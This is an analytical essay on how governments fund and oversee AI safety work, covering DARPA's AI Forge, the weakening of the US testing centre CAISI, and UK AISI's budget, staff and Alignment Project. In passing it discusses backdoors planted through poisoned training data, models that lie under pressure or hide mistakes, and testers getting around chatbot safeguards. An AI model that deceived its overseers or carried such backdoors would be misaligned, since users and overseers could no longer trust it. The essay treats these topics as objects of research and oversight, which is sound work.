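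Only American universities and military academies can lead projects. Each university may enter one proposal per round, on one challenge, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website. A council led by DARPA and NSF picks some teams to present at a pitch day and then chooses the winners. Companies provide computing power and access to models, and the teams are expected to release their results under open-source licences. After 12 months, each team demonstrates its results to the council.

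In *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, DARPA expected projects to cost between $750,000 and $3 million or more, with several awards a year. The first round limited each project to $1.5 million, not counting computing power. The Department of War's announcement lists $40 million for AI Forge but does not say how many years this covers. If all of it went to projects at the first-round limit, it would pay for 26.

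In August 2026 the website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects. Projects run for 12 months, so none can finish before August 2027, and it is much too early to judge the research. One can still ask whether anyone would recognise success on particular challenges.

One robustness challenge is making AI systems resilient to tampering with their training data. Even a small number of malicious files can create a "backdoor", a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a certain trigger. A funder could test a defence by having one team secretly poison a collection of data and another train a model on it, then checking how often the trigger works. Researchers might try to limit the influence of suspicious data, change how the model learns, or look for strange behaviour after training, but they could all accept the same test.

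DARPA has not stated a threshold for success, but it could easily add one. For example, it might require that an attacker who controls 500 files can trigger the backdoor no more than once in 1,000 attempts, and that the defence reduces the model's normal performance by no more than 1%. Experts would argue about the numbers, and a new type of attack might still get through, but everyone would know whether a team had met the target.

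The goal is much less clear in an interpretability challenge on how to evaluate AI systems for scientific discovery when they surpass human experts. Part of this is manageable, since a computer can check a formal proof and another laboratory can repeat an experiment. But DARPA also wants to evaluate explanations and research judgements, and suggests using expert opinion and automated judges, along with ways to test whether the judges are reliable. People who disagree about whether an AI system's research judgement is good may well disagree about the judges too.

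One way around this is to wait and see what researchers work on. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents the literature up to 2025 in various areas of AI research, asked them for research proposals, and compared these with what researchers in each area published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents' taste fell well short of the researchers'. The agents were better at finding the directions that people worked on than at turning them into concrete approaches. But this method measures agreement with a research community, and communities can be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of 19th-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. An agent that doubted this would have scored badly by this measure.

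DARPA says the workshop reached consensus on its challenges. Consensus is useful because companies and agencies are more likely to adopt results they asked for, and faster adoption is the programme's stated hope. But vague wording makes consensus easier. A company and an intelligence agency can both support "auditable autonomy" while having different audits in mind, and may discover the disagreement only when a team presents its results.

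### Sharpening a vague goal

Defenders of vague goals can reply that most research starts with them, and that researchers often learn what to measure by working on the problem. For example, the goal "AI should not deceive people" doesn't specify what to measure. Chen and colleagues defined deception more narrowly, as a model under pressure stating something it knows to be false. Researchers can test for this by asking a model a question in a neutral setting, asking again after giving it a reason to lie, and comparing the answers.

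The narrower goal leaves out some failures. For example, a model could mislead someone using only true statements, or hide a mistake over several days of work. If researchers forget this, they may achieve the narrower, measurable goal and believe they have achieved the original one. Someone has to keep checking that the narrower goal still represents the original, and that is itself a fuzzy judgement.

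A state can also make better measurement the goal. AISI's Alignment Project asks researchers for benchmarks of how well models do tasks with no single verifiable answer, such as giving research advice. The project fits Sarewitz and Nelson's advice because it tries to build part of the missing technical core before anyone promises a solution. One precedent outside AI is research on detecting nuclear tests above a stated size.

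DARPA plans to update AI Forge's challenges every six months, which gives officials regular opportunities to make the program's goals more precise. By late November 2026, GovSignals listed nine challenges for the second round, in four areas instead of three. The new area, AI assurance, includes a challenge on checking scientific results from systems that exceed human expertise. Its title is more precise than the original because it refers to a system's results, not its research judgement. Other changes seem to make the goals less precise. Poisoned training data no longer has its own challenge, and the closest title, "Sustain Secure and Available AI Through Compromise and Disruption", covers much more.

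The new list also came out before any project could have finished, so their final results cannot have shaped it. DARPA says it made the updates because AI research changes quickly. That is a good reason to replace an outdated problem, but it is different from learning through research what the goal should have been. ARIA has also revised the goals of its Safeguarded AI programme, and outsiders again find it hard to tell whether the funder has made a goal more precise or given up on it. They could tell more easily if the funder said in advance what would make it change the target. On poisoned data, for example, DARPA could start with 500 malicious files and announce that it will move to 5,000 once half the teams have met the first threshold.

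## Policy autonomy: independence from politicians and from AI companies

Policy autonomy requires independence from both politicians and AI companies. A funder can announce in advance what would make it change a target, but it may be unable to follow through if a minister overrules its experts or a company refuses them the models they need.

An agency that becomes more independent of politicians can become more dependent on AI companies, and vice versa. A testing office with no protection from ministers can look for allies among the companies, which have lobbyists and may value its tests, but it will then hesitate to publish anything that embarrasses them. Or it can move closer to the head of government, who may be able to make companies hand over their models. That reduces the companies' influence over the office but increases that of political advisers. A law could reduce both problems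 by giving the office the right to test models and publish its findings.

### How agencies earn autonomy, and how much they should have

In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls an agency autonomous when politicians and interest groups let it do what it wants, even though they would have preferred something else. Legal protection can't fully explain this, because politicians can change the law. Carpenter compared American government departments between 1862 and 1928. The Post Office and the Department of Agriculture gained considerable autonomy, while the Interior Department, under the same presidents and Congresses, did not.

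Carpenter attributes the difference largely to reputation. Officials in the successful departments had goals of their own and learned to do things nobody else in the country could do. They then won support from groups with little else in common, which made it hard for politicians to dismiss them as the tool of one party or industry. The Post Office, for example, began delivering mail to farms in the 1890s, which made it popular in the countryside. Congress later let it run a savings bank and a parcel service, although bankers and private delivery firms objected.

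Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) tells a similar story about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the drug industry. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety, despite repeated pressure from the company that wanted to sell it. Doctors abroad then found that it caused severe birth defects, and in 1962 Congress gave the FDA more power over drug testing. Concern for reputation can also distort an agency's judgement, since officials who fear public blame may worry more about approving a bad drug than about delaying a good one.

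If Carpenter is right, an AI testing office needs to publish its work. People outside government have no reason to trust its judgement if its reports stay secret, because they cannot find out whether it was right about a model.

Francis Fukuyama, another political scientist, argued in *What Is Governance?* (2013) that more autonomy is not always better. By his measure, an agency has less autonomy the more orders politicians give it and the more detailed those orders are. An agency with very little autonomy can only follow rules, even when they make no sense. An agency with too much sets its own goals, as the Japanese army did in the 1930s when it went to war in Manchuria without the government's approval. The best level lies between these extremes and depends on the agency's capacity. Politicians should give highly competent officials more freedom, but detailed rules do less harm than discretion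 when officials are badly trained or corrupt.

Fukuyama did not put numbers on this relationship, so a minister cannot use it to work out exactly how much freedom to give a testing institute. It suggests, though, that the amount should vary by task. A small group of machine learning specialists may know more than anyone else in government about whether a model can break into a bank's network, but they have no special expertise in whether the country should ban the model's export.

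### How the American institute lost its director and its reports

In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute test their models. President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and changed its mandate. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* says CAISI would be the industry's main point of contact in government and would test for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess the AI systems of America's adversaries and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

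A new government is entitled to change an agency's remit, but an office that defends American companies against foreign regulators may be reluctant to publish evidence those regulators could use.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, but he left after four days. A department official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to go in another direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). According to MeriTalk, the *Washington Post* reported that the White House forced him out after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the secretary of war had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

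It is reasonable to worry that a director who has just left a developer might favour his old employer or go back to it. But a rule on conflicts of interest would apply to every company, and officials would check for conflicts before hiring someone. If the *Post* is right, the White House instead removed a technical expert because of a political quarrel with one company.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over CAISI. In early May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). White House officials then told CAISI to take down the announcement while they finished an executive order on AI.

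President Trump signed the order on June 2. According to the Brennan Center, it lets developers voluntarily submit a model for up to 30 days of classified testing before they give it to other trusted partners. The order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of developing the tests, which measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks. One of those agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), also decides when developers and researchers may see the results.

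A week later, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect. The *Wall Street Journal* reported this in an article that Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

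Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals do the same. Budd (2026), a Republican senator who praised the NSA's expertise, still asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He thought its research helped companies and outside evaluators improve their own tests. CAISI could often publish a model's overall results and leave out the methods of attack.

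Fall resigned in July after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official told reporters that the appointment had always been temporary, although the department had announced him simply as the next director. Arvind Raman, who heads CAISI's parent institute, became acting director and was still doing both jobs in November.

The ban on publishing had at least one exception. In July CAISI released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with UK AISI of a new Chinese model. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The report was useful, but it is weak evidence of independence, because the White House had little reason to suppress a finding that a Chinese model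 trailed American ones. In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which Trump's AI Action Plan had told it to study.

CAISI became CAISSI in the autumn, after Trump began to call AI "super intelligence". In October CNA relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

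### Lost independence or gained influence

Critics of the new arrangement fear that political advisers will soften or suppress the centre's findings, partly to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center also argues in the ABC News report that treating model safety as a matter of national security favours secrecy and draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

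Others think the centre could gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. A White House official said the three officials were moved because the White House had trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department.

The case for moving closer is better than it may sound, because the centre had little influence where it was, however free it was to reach its own conclusions. In June the government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested them only days earlier, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that its evaluations hardly affected the decision. The president's advisers, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick had more influence.

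Britain provides some evidence that an institute can be influential without giving up its judgement. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with Britain's cybersecurity agency. The institute still finds and reports weaknesses in leading models. Under the American plan, however, political appointees would supervise the American institute's scientists rather than just take advice from one. Leung's advisory role seems less dangerous than that, though someone with both jobs may still feel pressure to keep unwelcome results from the prime minister.

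Influence that depends on individual politicians can also disappear quickly. Cairncross left his job in November, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, only weeks after news that CAISSI's officials would report to him.

On the available evidence, the centre has lost independence, and it is unclear whether it has gained influence. Two directors have left, it has mostly stopped publishing, and nobody has pointed to a decision that it changed from its new position. It might be giving excellent advice in private, but Carpenter's work suggests that private advice is a poor way to build a reputation that would survive the next change of president.

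### What the bill would protect

Congress has considered writing the centre into law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) on June 18, and the House science committee approved it unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The table applies the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) to the events of the past two years.

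| What happened | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| The commerce secretary rewrote the remit | Congress would set the main duties, and the secretary could not remove them |
| Two directors left within months | The department would still choose the director, with no fixed term and no protection from dismissal |
| The White House stopped most publication | The director could publish evaluations but would have no duty to do so |
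| Staff began reporting to the White House | The director would join White House discussions of AI policy and could advise the National Security Council directly |
| Companies decided which models to share | Testing would remain voluntary |

The bill would therefore protect the centre's existence better than its judgement. A director could publish an awkward report, but the commerce secretary could then replace them. The law would also expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. A fixed term for the director would help, and so would a duty to publish a summary of every evaluation within, say, 90 days or explain the delay to Congress in writing. A Senate bill adds audits by government watchdogs, according to congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Auditors could discover that someone had changed a finding, but probably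 long after the finding mattered.

The committee's unanimous vote suggests that the centre has the mixed support that Carpenter considers important. Members of both parties have defended it, and so has OpenAI, which in June called for it to have more resources and responsibilities.

OpenAI's support is harder to interpret. OpenAI may respect the centre's experts, or it may prefer them to security officials who could delay its products. A company also loses little by praising a tester that cannot stop a release. A developer's support would be more impressive if it continued after a damaging public report.

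### Access to models, and who hires the auditor

Because companies grant access to their models voluntarily, an institute may soften a report to keep its access to future models, even if the company makes no threat. The risk is greatest when one developer is far ahead, because the institute then has no comparable model to test. If five developers have similar models and have all agreed to the same terms, one that refuses access will attract attention.

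The House bill would add another form of dependence. The centre could not publish any information from a company without that company's consent, and no government could use the information to regulate what the company does. Some protection for trade secrets is necessary, or companies would share very little. But if test results counted as information from the company, a developer could let the centre test a model and then block publication of the results.

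Voluntary access can still produce unflattering results. Transformer notes that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none that CAISI found. The documents show that the developers are willing to admit weaknesses, but the developers wrote the documents themselves, so readers can't tell what they left out.

The White House's solution relies on auditors instead of a government tester. In a September 2026 accord, leading AI companies agreed to work with "independent auditors", who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The accord is voluntary, and by November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn told the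 Associated Press it was unclear what role this left for government testing.

An auditor that a company hires has a reason to keep its client happy. A draft House bill that Obernolte wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan would reduce the problem. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the centre would certify auditors, large developers would have to hire one, and the auditors would send their reports to the centre. Auditors could then lose their certificates for careless work. Companies would still choose their auditors, though, and might look for the most lenient. The government could go further by assigning an auditor to each company and collecting the fee itself.

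Auditing also does little to direct research. Auditors mostly apply existing methods, so someone else has to pay to develop better ones, as Britain is trying to do.

### Britain's new remit and the Alignment Project

When UK AISI changed its name in February 2025, ministers announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on serious risks, such as AI being used to help with weapons and cyberattacks, and set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. This was a political decision about the institute's direction, and critics who already thought the institute neglected fairness had reason to dislike it. But ministers made the decision publicly, and they did not tell the institute what to conclude about any model.

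UK AISI launched its largest alignment programme five months after adopting the word "security" in its name, although the change might have suggested that alignment would also suffer. AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put the fund at over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and made its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. An institute's grants and job advertisements are therefore better evidence of what it will study than a new name.

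The growth came partly from companies. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. That would pay for about 12 projects at the average grant of £450,000. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also support the fund. Other backers include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, and philanthropic groups such as Schmidt Sciences.

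UK AISI's list of priority questions guides the choice of topics, and an advisory board of seven outside experts leads the project. The government's announcement gives no details of who scores the proposals, whether backers see them, or what happens when a board member has a conflict of interest. These details matter because one member, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind, and another, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Both have relevant expertise, and a board without industry links would know less about how developers train their models. Peter Evans wrote about this difficulty in his work on embedded autonomy.

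OpenAI's money probably had little effect on the first round, because researchers had applied before the government announced it. It could have more effect later if UK AISI comes to rely on the money. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, says the aim is to support independent teams that test different assumptions and approaches, which is similar to Geoffrey Irving's argument for variety. Companies that help pay for a method may also be more willing to use it.

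Evidence from medicine gives some reason for caution. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for the research network Cochrane found that studies of drugs and medical devices were about 27% more likely to report favourable results when the manufacturer had sponsored them. But those companies were paying for tests of their own products, whereas OpenAI is adding to a common fund. The greater risk for the Alignment Project is probably in the choice of problems.

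### Keeping direction in public hands

Whether company money changes a fund's direction depends on the conditions attached to it. Suppose UK AISI would spend £8 million of a £27 million fund on monitoring AI agents, and OpenAI insists that its £5.6 million go to monitoring. The condition changes nothing, because the institute can put OpenAI's money toward the £8 million and spend more of its own money on other problems. But if the institute wanted to spend only £2 million on monitoring, the condition would divert £3.6 million from problems it considers more important. The simplest safeguard is to accept only money without conditions. If companies also pay several years in advance, they can't use the next payment to influence a current decision.

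The Health Effects Institute, an American organisation that studies air pollution, shows that joint funding can work. Since 1980 it has received its core funding in roughly equal parts from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, while its own board and expert committees choose and review the research. In the 1990s industry groups attacked a Harvard study that had linked fine particles in the air to early death. The institute paid independent researchers to reanalyse the data, and in 2000 they broadly confirmed the result, even though it went against carmakers' interests.

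This protection works partly because a regulator and the firms it regulates want different things, so each watches the other. The backers of the Alignment Project may have more similar interests. The British government, like OpenAI and Microsoft, wants people to adopt AI, and it presents alignment research partly as a way to encourage them. The government and the companies may not be eager to pay for a study showing that a popular safety method does not work.

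UK AISI could set aside some purely public money for studies of this kind. It could also choose its topics before it knows who will contribute, stop backers from seeing proposals, and make reviewers step aside when their employer has an interest in the outcome. Researchers should be able to publish without a backer's approval. None of this would cost much. If UK AISI also published its spending by topic, outsiders could check whether later funding rounds moved towards problems the companies already work on.

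## Bureaucratic capacity: staff, money, computing power and continuity

An institute can keep its backers from choosing its topics only if its own staff know which topics are worth choosing. That takes bureaucratic capacity, which governments often claim in terms too general to check. Five questions make it more concrete:

1. Does the agency hire on merit, and how does its pay compare with what the same people could earn elsewhere?
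2. Can its staff find a serious mistake in a company's test report or a researcher's proposal?
3. How much computing power can they use, and how long do they wait for it?
4. How many weeks pass between someone asking for money and receiving it?
5. Will the people and the budget still be there when the work ends?

An agency can do well on some of these and badly on others. UK AISI, for example, tests new models very quickly but lost several of its alignment researchers in 2026.

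### Evidence that capacity matters

The German sociologist Max Weber thought that capitalist economies would grow faster if governments hired officials on merit and gave them long, predictable careers. Evans and Rauch (1999), in *Bureaucracy and Growth*, tested this on 35 developing countries. They drew on 126 experts to score how closely each country's main economic agencies matched Weber's description, and compared the scores with growth between 1970 and 1990. Countries with higher scores grew faster, even after Evans and Rauch allowed for differences in initial income and education.

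Earlier studies had judged bureaucracies by ratings that consultancies sold to investors. The raters knew which economies were booming and may have assumed that those countries had good officials. An expert is less likely to make this mistake when answering a factual question, such as whether officials must pass an examination, although Evans and Rauch's experts also knew which countries had grown.

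In *Bureaucratic Structure and Bureaucratic Performance in Less Developed Countries*, Rauch and Evans compared the effects of merit recruitment, internal promotion and salaries. Merit recruitment had the clearest link with good performance, and they could not establish that salaries mattered. This is mildly encouraging for agencies that can't match company pay, but the ministries they studied faced little competition for staff from employers like today's AI companies.

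Later research on growth is more mixed. According to VoxEU's *Bureaucracy and development*, no country except oil exporters has become rich with a below-average bureaucracy, and increases in merit recruitment were associated with faster growth after the Second World War. A more recent article, also called *Bureaucracy and Growth*, questions whether Weber's kind of bureaucracy makes economies grow. Rich countries can afford better officials, so some of the correlation may come from wealth improving bureaucracy.

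Philipp Barteska and Jay Lee got around this problem by studying individual officials, in *Bureaucrats and the Korean Export Miracle*. South Korea had offices abroad that helped its firms find customers, and it regularly moved their managers between countries. Barteska and Lee could therefore compare Korean exports to the same country under different managers. They estimated that a manager one standard deviation better than average raised exports by more than a third. The results of Korea's export policy depended heavily on who carried it out, even though every manager worked for the same government under the same rules.

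American procurement offices do work closer to that of a research funder, which also has to write contracts and supervise outsiders. Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2020) studied federal contracts for services and construction. Because good offices might receive easier contracts, they used the deaths of certain employees, which reduce an office's competence for reasons unrelated to its contracts. They found that more competent offices had shorter delays, smaller cost overruns and fewer renegotiations.

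An earlier version, *Bureaucratic competence and procurement outcomes* (Decarolis and Iossa, 2018), estimated the effect of making every federal office as competent as NASA's, which ranked in the top 10%. Between 2010 and 2015, the government would have avoided 7.2 million days of delay and $13.5 billion in price renegotiations, or over $2 billion a year. Cooperation within an office seemed to explain much of the effect, so hiring a few brilliant people who don't work well together would probably not produce the same savings.

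These findings apply better to running a safety programme than to choosing its problems. Officials can easily see that a building is late, but a research project that studied the wrong problem would still look like a success by these measures if it finished on time and within budget.

### UK AISI's staff and what they have produced

UK AISI began with a meeting in 2023 between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In a *New York Times* article that The Indian Express republished in May 2026, Sunak recalled that the speed of progress had surprised even them. AISI mentioned just over 30 technical staff in an early description of itself. By March 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, according to the annual report of its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026). The *New York Times* figure of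 roughly 100 employees is probably too low, because AISI also employs policy, strategy and operations staff.

The staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Apart from senior leaders, they can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down company packages worth millions of dollars. Some describe the job as a "tour of duty", which is almost the opposite of the long career that Weber recommended. The field changes quickly, so there is a good case for hiring people who have just left a developer and know things a career official would not. But they may also expect to go back, which would give them a reason not to embarrass a company they hope to work for.

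Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who chairs the institute, sold his shares in Anthropic after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 investors thought it might soon be worth $900 billion. A possible future job at a company is a harder conflict of interest to deal with than shares, which can be sold. The institute could make staff wait a year before joining a company they had tested, though this would put off some of the people it most wants to hire.

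The institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and, according to the *Times*, found major safety gaps in every leading one. Its testers needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but kept it from the public. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. Other testers widely use Inspect, the institute's free software platform for running evaluations. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of tests and found that safeguards were improving but that testers could still get around them in every system, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*.

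The number of models tested mainly measures how busy the institute has been. The faults it has found are better evidence of its technical judgement, because developers know their own models well and have strong reasons to find faults before an outsider does. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, says companies try to fix the problems and report back.

It is less clear how much the institute knows about how companies build their models. The *Times* says the institute's researchers are not told how companies train the leading models, while AISI claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if companies describe some methods and withhold others. The missing details would matter more for alignment than for testing safeguards, since a researcher can break a safeguard without knowing how the model learned to refuse.

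### Which budget figure is right

Press reports give very different figures for the institute's budget. Mint, for example, says it received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, which makes it sound as if the institute got more than three years' money at once. Government documents explain most of the differences.

| Figure | Period | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million | April 2025 to March 2026 | One year's research budget |
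| £240 million | April 2026 to March 2030 | Four years' research budget, at £60 million a year |
| £360 million | Not stated | The total government backing reported in May 2026 |
| £120 million | Not stated | Extra money announced in October 2026 |

The yearly figures come from DSIT's (2025) research spending plans. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the government had announced the £240 million in June 2025 as part of a wider spending settlement, which is probably why Mint assigned it to that year. Adding the £66 million gives £306 million. The other £54 million in the *Times* total may be earlier spending, but the article gives no breakdown. The £240 million and the new £120 million also add up to £360 million, but this must be a coincidence, because the *Times* article appeared five months before the government announced the £120 million.

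Until October 2026, the institute's budget was due to fall by 9%, from £66 million to £60 million, and then stay the same for four years. If prices rose by 2% a year, the budget would buy about a sixth less in the last year than in 2025/26. DSIT described the money as enough to "maintain current operations", although DSIT's overall research budget was due to grow faster than inflation.

The new money could make a large difference, depending on how long it has to last. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards but doesn't give a period, though it specifies three years for a smaller grant to another institute. If UK AISI received the money evenly over the three years from April 2027, it would get an extra £40 million a year, raising its annual budget to £100 million. Over ten years,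 it would get only an extra £12 million a year.

Either way, the institute has much more money than its American counterpart, then still called CAISI, which the *Times* reported in May 2026 would receive about $10 million that year. A four-year budget also lets it hire people and start projects without worrying each spring about whether it can pay for them, although DSIT says it may move money between years and cut programmes that disappoint. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the October Budget set aside £40 million for a new government unit to investigate AI agents that go out of control, which will presumably compete with the institute for staff.

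### Irving's account and the founding of Resolution

A budget does not keep people in their jobs, as Geoffrey Irving's move from Google DeepMind to the institute shows. He thought that technical work close to policy was even shorter of senior researchers than company safety teams were. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving recalls asking many people whether he should move, and all but one thought he should. Before accepting, he asked what he would work on if other people were already doing evaluations. When someone asked what he thought, he filled a whiteboard with ideas.

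At first, Irving spent about 80% of his time on narrow technical work, mainly safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use under stated conditions. By the end, he spent about 80% giving broader advice to most of the institute's research teams, and the rest on alignment. He also directly advised officials, who asked him within days of his arrival to check the technical wording of the commitments that governments were negotiating with AI companies for the May 2024 Seoul summit.

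Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that the friction people often expect researchers to face in government has "in many ways reduced", and he calls the institute his favourite job so far. He thinks the friction has eased because officials tend to give a team more freedom when it has used its existing freedom to produce good results.

Irving's explanation is plausible, though his account is probably fairly generous, since he left on good terms and still advises the institute. A chief scientist also meets fewer obstacles than a junior researcher trying to get software approved. If freedom does depend on results, a younger institute that starts with strict rules and little money may never produce the results that would persuade officials to relax the rules.

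Irving says he left for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He is now chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in 2026 under the name Sequent. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of UK AISI's alignment team helped found it with people from Timaeus, a research group that applies mathematical theories of learning to alignment. Resolution says more researchers from the AISI team have since joined. It expects to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to use AI systems for much of its research.

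Resolution had hoped to raise $100–150 million and received $160 million from a single philanthropic funder, according to its post *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Of this, $108 million is certain, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation.

By comparison, UK AISI took about seven months between announcing the Alignment Project and naming the first grant recipients, who shared a much smaller fund. The comparison is a little unfair, because the institute ran an open competition and had to choose 60 projects, while Coefficient Giving dealt with one group whose leaders were already well known. A government that gave $160 million to a former colleague after six weeks of private conversations would rightly face questions. Still, a researcher with offers from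 both a company and a university may not wait seven months. Officials could shorten the wait by reserving open competitions for large grants and letting staff approve small ones within a few weeks.

The alignment team had run the Alignment Project, so some of the people who chose its first grants now work elsewhere while the projects continue. Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce and that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people as everyone else. But Irving now thinks the field needs more independent groups, and Britain has in effect helped to create a large one that American philanthropy will pay for. That is a good result if the British government mainly wants more alignment research, but a worse one if it wants to direct the research, because it has lost some of the people best able to do so.

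### What the money buys at company prices

The budgets look small compared with what companies pay. At the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, £120 million is $161 million, almost exactly the size of Resolution's grant. The table shows what each sum would buy for one year if all of it were spent on one thing. The calculations rest on three assumptions: a senior researcher at a company costs $2 million a year, which is at the low end of "multimillion-dollar" pay; UK AISI pays 30% on top of its £145,000 salary for pensions and taxes; and an advanced AI chip rents for $3 an hour.

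| Sum | Researchers at company pay | Researchers at UK AISI's top normal salary | AI chips running all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's planned annual budget, £60 million | 40 | 320 | 3,100 |
| The extra £120 million | 80 | 640 | 6,100 |
| Resolution's grant, $160 million | 80 | 630 | 6,100 |

The real numbers would be much lower, since an organisation needs both people and computers and has to last longer than a year. If Resolution employed 60 people for four years, it would have about $670,000 a year for each person, including computing power. It says it pays well above the norm for universities and nonprofits but cannot match the shares that companies offer.

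Low pay at UK AISI probably has more to do with the rules and politics of public pay than with a small budget. If all of its 100 or so technical staff earned £145,000, their salaries would cost £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the institute's 2025/26 budget. Doubling those salaries would cost about £19 million more a year, including pensions and taxes, which the new money could cover for several years.

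Even a doubled salary would be about a fifth of the company package in the table. It might keep someone who was considering a move to a nonprofit, but the institute would still have to compete with companies in other ways. Irving recommends the institute for its access to senior decision-makers and the chance to see research change policy. Davies joined instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, and was leading the team of attackers at 25.

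Computing power is a smaller problem than it appears from the table. UK AISI has priority access to public computers on which Britain is spending over £1.5 billion, so it does not need to rent all its chips. Outsiders can't judge how good this arrangement is without knowing how many hours the institute receives and how long its researchers wait. The biggest companies have hundreds of thousands of chips, but few safety experiments need that many, and Resolution, for instance, plans no large training runs.

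Companies' own models are harder to replace with public money. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from UK AISI, will receive up to £200 million in credits for models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That is more than three years of UK AISI's planned budget, although the credits cost the companies less than their face value to provide. A lab that built its research around donated credits could struggle to continue if a company stopped donating them.

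AI agents that do research may also change what a budget can buy. Chen and colleagues estimated that their agents cost $4 an hour. At that rate, running one all year would cost about $35,000, so the institute could run seven for the price of one researcher on its top normal salary. The agents would help mainly with failures that benchmarks already measure.

### Whether a state needs its own experts

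Many people who want governments to build capacity assume that only experts inside government can direct experts outside it. Two pieces of evidence support this view. Britain's health department struggled as a customer for medical research in the 1970s, and Bruce and colleagues found that American officials tended to choose closer control where government scientists nearby understood the subject.

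A government could hire an intermediary, such as a nonprofit or a contractor, to choose and supervise the research. Intermediaries can pay more than the civil service and recruit faster. Britain could hire Resolution, whose staff have helped run a government alignment fund and whose grant includes a small budget for funding other researchers.

This would work well for some tasks, such as finding ways around a model's safeguards. An official with modest training can watch a contractor demonstrate each attack and pay for the ones that work.

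Choosing alignment research is harder to delegate, because nobody can easily check the choices. Resolution believes strongly in theory and in automated research, and might in good faith prefer proposals that resemble its own work. An official who did not understand the proposals could hire a second intermediary to review Resolution's decisions, but would then have to decide which to believe. The government would also need an expert to choose the intermediaries.

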